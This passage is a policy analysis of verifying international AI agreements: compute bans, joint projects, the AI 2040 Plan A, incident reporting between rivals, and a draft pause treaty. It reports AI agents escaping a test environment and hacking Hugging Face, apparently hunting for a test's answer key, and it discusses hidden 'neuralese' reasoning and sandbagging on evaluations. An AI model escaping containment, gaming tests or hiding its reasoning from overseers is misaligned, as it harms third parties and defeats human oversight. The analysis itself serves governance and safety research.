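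Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify the pooling of resources under this agreement, because an institution they run together normally gives them enough information about how it uses their contributions. The ban on rival projects is much harder to verify, because states would have to confirm another negative claim, that no such projects exist.

One approach to the ban is to arrange chips outside the project in fixed configurations that make very large training runs slow and expensive. One estimate puts the extra cost for a violator at about a hundredfold. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the chips were doing, but the arrangement would hamper legitimate work and could not completely stop a determined state. Another approach is to keep the chips locked until the developer has shown that its training plan complies. This could enforce an actual ban without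 hampering other work, but a person or a trusted computer system would have to examine the plan, which is very sensitive.

Either approach works only on chips that the inspectors know about. Suppose the world has 3 million advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the treaty bans runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. If inspectors missed 10% of the chips, their owner could complete a forbidden run in about three months. With 1%, the run would take more than two and a half years, which might give inspectors enough time to find the site. But if better algorithms could produce the same ability with a tenth of the computation, 1% of the chips would also be enough in three months. As algorithms improved, the count would have to become more complete every year to keep the project exclusive.

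Proposals differ on who should belong to the project. Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and their leading companies, loosely modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage and model theft. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls closer to work in progress than a finished publication, favours an international project. It attributes most of the gains to giving the project a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

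Belfield's partnership would reduce the number of Western developers, but China could still build the same systems unless it separately accepted a ban. A project that included China could be exclusive, but Chinese staff would then work close to the weights that the security measures were meant to keep from Beijing. An exclusive project therefore requires the two rivals to trust each other with the technology, or at least to own it jointly in a way that stops either from taking it.

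### Would a monopoly frighten everyone else?

If the project excludes a major power, its success could undermine the stability aim. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI progress becomes so rapid that whoever builds AGI first can settle the world's future alone, handing some power back to others only if it chooses to. Forethought admits that the scenario is speculative, but an excluded government might still act on it because it would have to decide before knowing whether the scenario was true.

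*Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests that centralising American AGI development might provoke China to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Centralisation might also make a pause less likely, because leaders who had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically harder to slow down. But having fewer Western competitors could reduce racing within the West, so the overall effect on racing is unclear. The paper tentatively opposes centralisation because it would concentrate power.

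Good security can add to a rival's fears. A bunker can protect model weights well from thieves, but a rival may see it as a hidden weapons project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of an international ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines, so that countries can trust each other not to develop AI in secret. A state can't make the same site both fully secure and fully reassuring to rivals. It could build the data centre in the open and rely on encryption, guards and restricted networks, but the building would then be easier to bomb. If the country's whole programme depended on it, an enemy might be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

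Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities. A national project ranks first for security but last for peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and preventing misuse by its own operators. An allied project ranks first on those last three. Misuse by operators is easy to overlook because securing a model against outsiders does nothing to restrain the government that controls it. The ranking is Belfield's judgment, and Beijing might well disagree, since an alliance containing nearly the whole advanced chip supply chain could look more threatening than the United States alone.

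### Easier to watch, harder to correct

Concentration has clearer advantages for the loss-of-control aim. Inspectors can watch one site more closely than 20, and a developer without competitors has less reason to shorten its safety tests. But fewer people outside the project would have the models and experience to notice its mistakes, and if everyone used the same system, a flaw its developers missed would appear everywhere at once.

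Events in the summer of 2026 support both sides of this argument. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing. With only one developer, there would probably have been fewer such incidents. But outsiders could compare three companies using their own methods, which they couldn't do under a monopoly, and the similar failures showed that the problem was unlikely to be one firm's carelessness.

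A joint project could keep some of this independence by letting several member states run their own evaluation teams. The teams would need experts whose careers did not depend on the project, and such experts might become scarce if the best researchers all joined it.

### Can states share the benefits without sharing the weights?

Preventing misuse requires limiting the number of copies of the weights, but those copies can still have many owners and beneficiaries. Supporters of concentration therefore propose joint ownership, guaranteed access and a share of the profits. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* offers a precedent for joint ownership. States founded Intelsat to build and own a global satellite communications system. This shows that governments can jointly own a commercially and strategically important technology, but it is weaker evidence that they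 would do so with one they expected to decide wars.

Owners could also divide control by technical means. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which would give each a veto. This should reassure any party that fears the others will act alone. But if the same rule applied to an emergency shutdown, one party could block it. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about emergency powers and compare the problem to vetoes in the UN Security Council.

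They also examine what states outside a project might receive. The options range from money to the model itself.

| What a state receives | What it may have to show in return | Can the sender withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash from AI profits** | Possibly nothing | Yes, by stopping payment |
| **Online access to a model** | That it prevents resale and misuse | Yes, because the sender keeps the data centres |
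| **AI chips** | That it prevents resale and unapproved transfers | Only if the chips need a continuing licence |
| **A finished model** | That its staff, networks and data centres protect the weights | Not reliably, once the state has a copy |

The options that spread the least danger also leave the recipient most dependent. A country could lose its online access during a diplomatic quarrel, so Harack and colleagues expect some states to think it dangerous to build important services on a promise of access. Giving the recipient a copy of the finished model would make it more independent, but would create another site to guard. If a project with one site placed copies in ten partner countries, the yearly risk of theft would rise from the invented 2% to about 20%.

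No technical measure entirely removes this conflict. A sending state could make its promise more credible by signing long contracts or giving recipients a vote on any decision to cut access. These steps would help only if the sender would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, which might not be true during a war.

### The nuclear bargain

States accepted a comparable inequality in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which are voluntary for the five. In return, the treaty provides for cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, which the IAEA supports with technical assistance, and commits all members to negotiate in good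 faith on disarmament.

Power within the IAEA is also unequal. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22. The agency cannot punish violators itself and has to refer cases to the UN Security Council. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency's inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues still consider the agency's inspection powers vital, and they see shared benefits as a way to persuade states to join an AI agreement.

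AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology because its supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the production of AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. He would use that concentration to limit supply to countries that accept the safeguards, as the nuclear treaty does with nuclear trade. He concedes that critics could call this an unfair divide, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

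The analogy fails in other ways too. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but they can't establish that a state has deleted every copy of a file. The nuclear treaty also limits its weapon states to the five that had tested a weapon before 1967. In AI, the same ability becomes cheaper to build each year, so a treaty would have to deny it to a growing number of countries able to build it.

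An AI treaty would also offer less to the countries it excludes than nuclear agreements do. A country can run reactors on low-enriched uranium that is useless for a bomb, and it can prosper without any reactors. A powerful AI model may contain both the medical knowledge a country wants and the knowledge of pathogens the treaty is meant to restrict. Safeguards can partly separate the two, but only while the country uses the model through an online service that someone else runs.

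AI inspections would also have to cover the leading states, whereas inspections under the nuclear treaty mostly check countries that have no nuclear weapons. The most dangerous AI systems will first appear in the countries that already lead. A treaty that exempted those countries might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would do nothing to prevent loss of control and very little for stability between the United States and China. If the leaders accepted inspections, they would also have a better answer to the charge of unfairness.

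### What the excluded states want

Many governments outside the leading group have asked for both safety and a share of the technology. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including India and China, signed a statement calling for narrower digital divides and less market concentration. The United States and Britain did not sign. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for control of frontier models and asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They did not propose a single project or a ban on new developers.

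None of the five nuclear-weapon states was among the original signatories. The United Arab Emirates signed, as did South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan, which gave up those it inherited from the Soviet Union. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that he wanted his country to benefit from AI, but that its risks crossed borders and effective safeguards would therefore require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times.

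India, Japan and South Korea did not join the call. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, India has consistently argued that governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capabilities. India has similarly objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory and has never joined. According to the newspaper's commentary, the dialogue between Washington and Beijing could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else, and India should help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle those terms between themselves.

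The September call asked that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", and that evaluators receive enough access to judge the risks. It did not ask for copies of the models either. If a project with one site sent the weights to evaluators in each of the 20 signatory countries, the risk of theft in the invented example would rise from 2% to about 35% a year. If the evaluators instead travelled to the project and tested the model there, no new copies would be made, but the host government could refuse them visas.

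## Can rivals share AI research and incident reports without spreading dangerous knowledge?

Evaluators who visit a laboratory learn how it trains its models, even if they take no weights home. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China that would deliberately share such knowledge. Both countries would guard their model weights but open nearly all their other AI research to each other and to the public.

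The plan is written as a year-by-year story, which the authors present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, defended the plan in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

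### How Plan A would work

Under Plan A, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. The team estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* notes that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

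A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, divides the monitored sites into inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, and research data centres, which train new models and run experiments. Technology companies still own the research centres, but American and Chinese monitors make sure that all activity there goes into two databases. The closed database holds the weights and some of the training data, and nobody can read it directly. The open database holds code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone may request material from the open database, and whatever leaves the site also goes into a public archive. Members of the public can also buy computing time at the site and experiment on partly trained models.

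To stop anyone from smuggling out weights among the permitted material, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief who controlled the whole connection could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in 12 days. If inspection kept the hidden data below a thousandth of the traffic, the theft would take about 32 years. Astral Codex Ten's claim that such a theft would take decades therefore depends, for a model of this size, on inspecting the traffic as well as limiting it.

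AI development continues under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI systems reach the level of the best human experts. They use those systems to study alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses that the deal creates no central regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, and the two bargain when they disagree. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes an example from the plan. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results with a method that would let models keep learning after release. Safety tests examine a model before release, so later learning could make them worthless. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents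 threaten each other until they agree to a ban. The critic objects that a treaty should include a procedure for settling such disputes, and that governments will hesitate to sign one without it. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present.

### Making new computing capacity destroyable

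Factories keep making chips while the deal lasts. A passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* would cap the growth of computing production, but only at fourfold a year. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year from superintelligence in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra computing power and four years of research might leave it only a month away. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares the accumulated chips to "dry tinder", because a badly managed slowdown could make the later race faster and more dangerous.

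Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the computing capacity that the other had built since the deal began. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they receive a code from the rival. The other is to build the new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then seize the data centres without attacking the owner's home territory, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before they were captured. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods.

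The provision would clearly weaken stability, since each government could cripple part of the other's economy. The critique points out that radar can show whether an enemy has launched missiles, while governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to decide whether a rival's AI was becoming dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also trigger the destruction because it expected to lose less. Placing the data centres abroad would mean fewer deaths in an attack, but it would not remove that temptation.

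### Why the authors want open research

Openness would serve the loss-of-control aim by letting more people look for mistakes. Today, regulators judging a new training method depend largely on the company that invented it, because few other experts can see the evidence. If the company published its work, academics and competitors could examine it too. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly visits by auditors. A company could run a forbidden experiment between visits, or persuade a few overworked auditors that the experiment was harmless safety research. If the company's logs were published continuously, it could not predict who would analyse them or how.

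Openness might also weaken the incentive to develop dangerous methods. Many current models reason in text that people can read, which helps supervisors notice bad intentions. A company might gain an advantage by replacing this text with internal signals that people can't read, called "neuralese". Under Plan A, its competitors would see the method at once, so the company would have sacrificed safety for very little advantage. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that competitors can copy the method quickly. A company with far more chips could still gain more from the published method than its competitors.

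Plan A would serve the stability aim because each government could see that the other had no hidden lead in its monitored laboratories. It also partly addresses the danger that accurate information will alarm the weaker side, because the information includes the methods that side needs to catch up. Kokotajlo acknowledges that giving up the American lead in algorithms would be a serious concession. In return, the deal would lock in some of the American lead in computing power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would repel Beijing, which would see it as containment.

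The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a security boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The researchers could come and go, but the only information to leave the site would be partly redacted reports and the weights sent to inference data centres. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send messages. The authors very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithms would leak under total openness, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They accept the extra leakage because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

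These percentages do not show who receives the algorithms. Under filtered transparency, most leaks would come from researchers who remembered what they had seen and told their governments. Total openness would give the same algorithms to anyone with an internet connection. This difference matters little for stability between Washington and Beijing, but a great deal for preventing misuse.

### What outside evaluators can learn today

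An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues for research transparency from its author's experience at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The author had recently helped investigate the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance that each question was clearly connected to that risk. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said that theirs did not. But it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

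Lawyers and public relations staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the material. When more experts saw it, they raised considerations the group had missed. A friend of the author compared the process to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

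With open research, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could often see for themselves whether a rule was being followed. The author doubts that this is feasible, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author therefore expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, but warns that it would leave people less able to know whether they could trust powerful AI systems.

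METR's experience is good evidence that narrow questions and company redactions produce poor oversight, but weaker evidence for publishing everything. Auditors who could ask open questions and consult many vetted experts would avoid many of the same problems without revealing dangerous methods to terrorists.

### Can a secret model protect a published recipe?

Kokotajlo says his answer on misuse is perhaps less satisfying than his answers to the other problems. Terrorists would not get a model's weights, so they could not undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Governments would also invest heavily in defences against attacks that AI might assist. These measures address people who use someone else's model, but a group that builds its own from published methods need not train it to refuse.

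Suppose that training a model able to help with a biological weapon takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a group has 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training would take almost eight years. If published algorithms cut the computation to a tenth, it would take about nine and a half months, and if they cut it to a hundredth, 29 days. The group would still need data and skilled engineers, and Plan A keeps some training data closed. Plan A estimates that a secret project would take more than a decade, but that is the time needed to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, which a group planning an attack does not need.

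One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, made a broader version of the objection. If researchers are free to publish, the critic argued, someone will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres will then achieve little. The critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods and security clearances for those who work with them. Chinese researchers and officials would also work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Under this proposal, the two governments could still watch each other, but the rest of the world would learn much less.

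One author replied that restricting what researchers may say would damage public judgment of AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable once both governments knew an algorithm that either could run in secret. The critic answered that the main benefit was delay. A third participant thought small laboratories were unlikely to make such a breakthrough, and estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computation.

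Plan A's main defence against leaks is to stop dangerous algorithms from being invented. But regulators often cannot recognise a dangerous method until someone has tried it. In the plan's example of models that keep learning, companies worldwide notice a Chinese result before the presidents agree to ban the method. The ban can stop further work in monitored data centres, but a hidden project could still use the result. Delaying publication briefly while inspectors from both countries examine new results would do more to prevent misuse, but it would sacrifice some of the rapid public scrutiny that makes openness attractive.

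According to the critique, Plan A would ban any further advanced open-weight models. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work acceptably without the ban. Dropping the ban may satisfy critics who worry about government control of AI, but it would remove the barrier that Kokotajlo's answer about terrorists relies on.

### What does each kind of information give away?

Plan A treats most research as one category, but rivals could share some parts of it much more safely than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses areas of safety research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Both sides need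 to trust a verification device, so each gains from helping to design it. But either could plant a hidden flaw in the design, so both would have to test the device independently.

The same criteria help to sort the information that a treaty might require.

| | What sharing it achieves | What it may give away | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety methods** | More people can test and use them | Ways to make models more capable | Publish them after checking for this side effect |
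| **Capability test results** | Warning that a model is becoming dangerous | Which model is worth stealing, and sometimes how to do harm | Report only whether it passed an agreed level |
| **Training algorithms** | Early notice of dangerous methods, and less fear of a hidden lead | Cheaper training for everyone | Show them to vetted inspectors from both sides |
| **Vulnerabilities** | Owners can repair their systems | A way into systems nobody has repaired | Tell the software's maker first |
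| **Incident forensics** | Evidence of what happened and whether anyone ordered it | Attack methods and weaknesses in defences | Send a summary, and let a small joint team read the logs |

Safety methods are usually the safest to share, but some also make AI more capable. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* mentions model designs that are easier to interpret and also learn from less data. Publishing such a design would help researchers understand AI systems, but it would also help anyone train more powerful ones. By contrast, a procedure for shutting down a misbehaving agent reveals little about how to build agents.

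Capability test results are harder to share safely because the most convincing evidence is often the most dangerous. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can help make a pathogen more infectious. It could tell its rival only that the model had exceeded an agreed danger level. An exact score would also show how far ahead the laboratory was. The questions and the model's answers would let the rival check the result, but they might amount to instructions for modifying the pathogen. Developers could also train later models on published questions, which would make the test less useful.

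States could more easily share the test procedure: how long evaluators work with the model, what tools it may use, and how they look for deliberate underperformance. Two governments that followed the same procedure could compare results without seeing each other's questions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-Chinese dialogue to lead to an exchange of testing practices, which would be an example of this if it covered methods and left out the dangerous content.

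Mandatory disclosure can also discourage testing. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns of "safety theater", in which companies avoid research that might embarrass them because they could not hide the results. A treaty that required disclosure would therefore also have to require tests, because otherwise a company could comply by learning as little as possible about its own model.

### How would a government report an AI break-in to a rival?

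A notification rule would have to cover incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. If the agents had entered a Chinese government laboratory instead, the Chinese government might have suspected the US government of ordering an attack.

The US government might not have known that American AI agents were involved. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule that required notice within 24 hours of an attack would have been impossible to obey. The 24 hours should start when a company discovers that its system may be involved. The victim's government also needs a way to ask whether a test is under way, and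 laboratories need searchable logs to answer within hours.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, Washington could report in stages.

| | What Washington would disclose | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Within hours** | An AI agent probably caused the intrusion, no official is known to have ordered it, whether it has stopped, and whom to call | The model's design and the purpose of the test |
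| **Within days** | Which Chinese systems the agents entered, what they copied or changed, and how to block them | How the agents found the flaws, and working attack code |
| **Within weeks** | Why the test environment failed, in general terms, and what has changed | Weights, full logs and details of other weaknesses |

Beijing would have good reason to doubt the first message, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. Washington could make its account more credible by listing intrusions that China had not yet found. Chinese investigators could compare the list with their own records and check that the activity stopped when Washington said it had. These checks would confirm much of the account without exposing the model. They would not prove that nobody ordered the attack, so a serious case might still require a small joint team to read the logs under managed access.

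The early messages should say little about the agents' motives. The 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July, describes the incident as a search for a test's answer key. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored them. Such a correction is normal in an investigation, but a suspicious rival could take it for a change of story.

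Software flaws are the hardest item to withhold because the victim needs to know about a flaw to fix it. But the same information would let Chinese intelligence attack others who use the software. Washington could tell the software's maker first and advise China to disconnect the affected service until a repair was ready. This would protect third parties for a few days, but it would mean asking China to switch off a system without knowing exactly why.

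The general cause of the escape is much safer to share, and sharing it would benefit both countries, since Chinese laboratories may use test environments with the same weakness. If they knew that a test site had an unguarded connection to the internet, they could check their own sites for one without needing the sequence of commands that the agents used.

Plan A would need an exception for such cases. Its open database includes prompts and the models' written reasoning, so after a similar escape from a research data centre, anyone could request a record of how the agents carried out the attack. The plan allows a small amount of sensitive information to stay closed, and the governments could include attack records in it until the software's users had installed fixes. The company should not decide this alone, because it could use the exception to hide an embarrassing safety failure.

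## What access does a verified pause need, and what does that access cost?

Plan A would not pause AI development until the mid-2030s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wants a pause much sooner. A pause here means an agreed halt to AI development above a stated level of scale or capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft treaty for MIRI, mainly to prevent loss of control. They accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking sensitive information and might have to last for decades.

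### Limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and apply the rules on training runs.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²² FLOP** | No approval or monitoring |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Advance report, review of all code and training data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
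| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Forbidden |
| **More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model** | Forbidden |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they set the compute limit low. This also leaves some margin for better algorithms. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving models whose weights are already public.

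Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On favourable assumptions about their speed, they could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

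Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty needs a chip limit far below the size that inspectors can reliably detect, so it would have to depend on sales records, domestic police and informants to find smaller sites.

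Each government would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Monitoring at declared sites would combine inspectors, cameras, power and network sensors, and repeat runs of declared work. Inspectors could also require slow connections between groups of chips. This would hinder large training runs, which need constant communication between chips, more than answering users' questions, which needs much less. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

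The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, the same number the United States demanded from the Soviet Union in 1960. But the Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has yet used the procedure. A veto under the draft would raise suspicion, but the other government would have only its own intelligence to rely on.

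### Why the draft also restricts research

Chip limits would soon fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in about four years. Sixteen undeclared chips could then do that computation in a week, in a run small enough to need no approval.

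Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. A similar discovery during a pause could make thousands of small sites dangerous with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need even fewer chips.

The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips, because both would make violations harder to find. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any research that the technical body banned. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

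Three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) gave a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, in which he called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which he wrote in June 2026, explains why this is difficult. It cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Anyone could own twice that many without declaring them.

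However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only at scale. A secret team would therefore eventually want a large cluster. Inspectors reviewing the training code could notice an unfamiliar method if the team used a monitored cluster, but not if it used its own hidden data centre.

The paper's rough guess is that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10% would stretch the four years above to about 42. Progress might slow less than that, because a government running a secret project could choose the best researchers and the most promising ideas.

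### Access to people, records and experiments

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on such research. Inspectors might interview researchers, track where they work and station auditors in their laboratories. Companies might keep records of meetings and code changes, register research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Software might screen code, training runs and the questions people ask AI models. Some measures are ready to use, but others need years of development.

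Each measure would expose collateral information, and different people would have reason to object.

| What inspectors would examine | What else they might learn | Whom this would alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip registers and transfers** | Which small sites serve spies or soldiers, and when they expand | Armed forces and intelligence services |
| **Code and data for permitted runs** | Training methods, medical or banking records, classified material | Companies, the public and ministries |
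| **Power, network and workload measurements** | Work schedules, faults and sudden activity in a crisis | Military planners and data-centre owners |
| **Saved copies of a model in training** | The weights themselves | The developer, and anyone worried about theft |
| **A suspected secret site** | Whatever the site really does | Its operator, even if it is complying |
| **Researchers' jobs and testimony** | Who has rare skills, and who is unhappy | Counter-intelligence services and the researchers |
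| **Notes, code and research plans** | Unpublished ideas and failed attempts | Companies and their investors |
| **Questions put to AI models** | What customers and officials are working on | Users, civil-liberties groups and governments |

Measures aimed at people look practical because the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But a list of those people would also help a rival's intelligence service decide whom to recruit. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview each other's researchers, and whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. A security service could easily see this as a programme to encourage defection. Scher and colleagues concede that financial rewards might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. They suggest letting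 the researcher's government observe the interview to prevent misconduct, but a frightened researcher would then be less likely to talk.

The draft's promises about confidentiality also conflict. Inspectors must protect sensitive information, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Any other country that joined would therefore open its AI industry to both powers. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider such exceptions unfair.

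A verified pause needs more access as AI improves. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance AI research on their own. By June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but very few people who might reveal it, so inspectors would have to rely less on interviews and more on checking what people ask AI models to do. Software could screen those requests and report only suspected violations, but a rival would need proof that every request was screened. Monitoring AI systems that do research would raise fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring human researchers.

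MIRI argues against waiting partly because inspectors would then need to see far more. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on training, but afterwards they must also control how people use the model.

### How long would a rival have to respond?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries would voluntarily keep to a pause. One country is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. Either can secretly resume development.

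Gan treats the leader's response window as the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's own programme. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. This is longer than the six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. But computing power doubles every six months, so the follower catches up faster if it starts its violation later. After a year of pause it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though neither side has advanced during the pause.

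Each country then compares four outcomes. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth *C* = 2.5 to each country, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth *T* = 3.2. An open race is worth *R* = 1.0, and continuing to wait while the rival advances is worth 0.6. A country that discovers a violation in time would therefore restart its own programme, and the cheat would end up in an open race.

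Monitoring must make cheating unattractive. Suppose it would detect a violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that a cheat escapes detection within the window is e^(−*mw*). Compliance pays at least as well as cheating when

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* + e^(−*mw*) × *T*

which gives the deterrence condition

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

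With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a violation in time. A shorter window requires a higher *m*.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. If each unit of *m* costs a country *c*, it will join only if restraint remains at least as good as an open race after this cost. The participation condition is

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *c*

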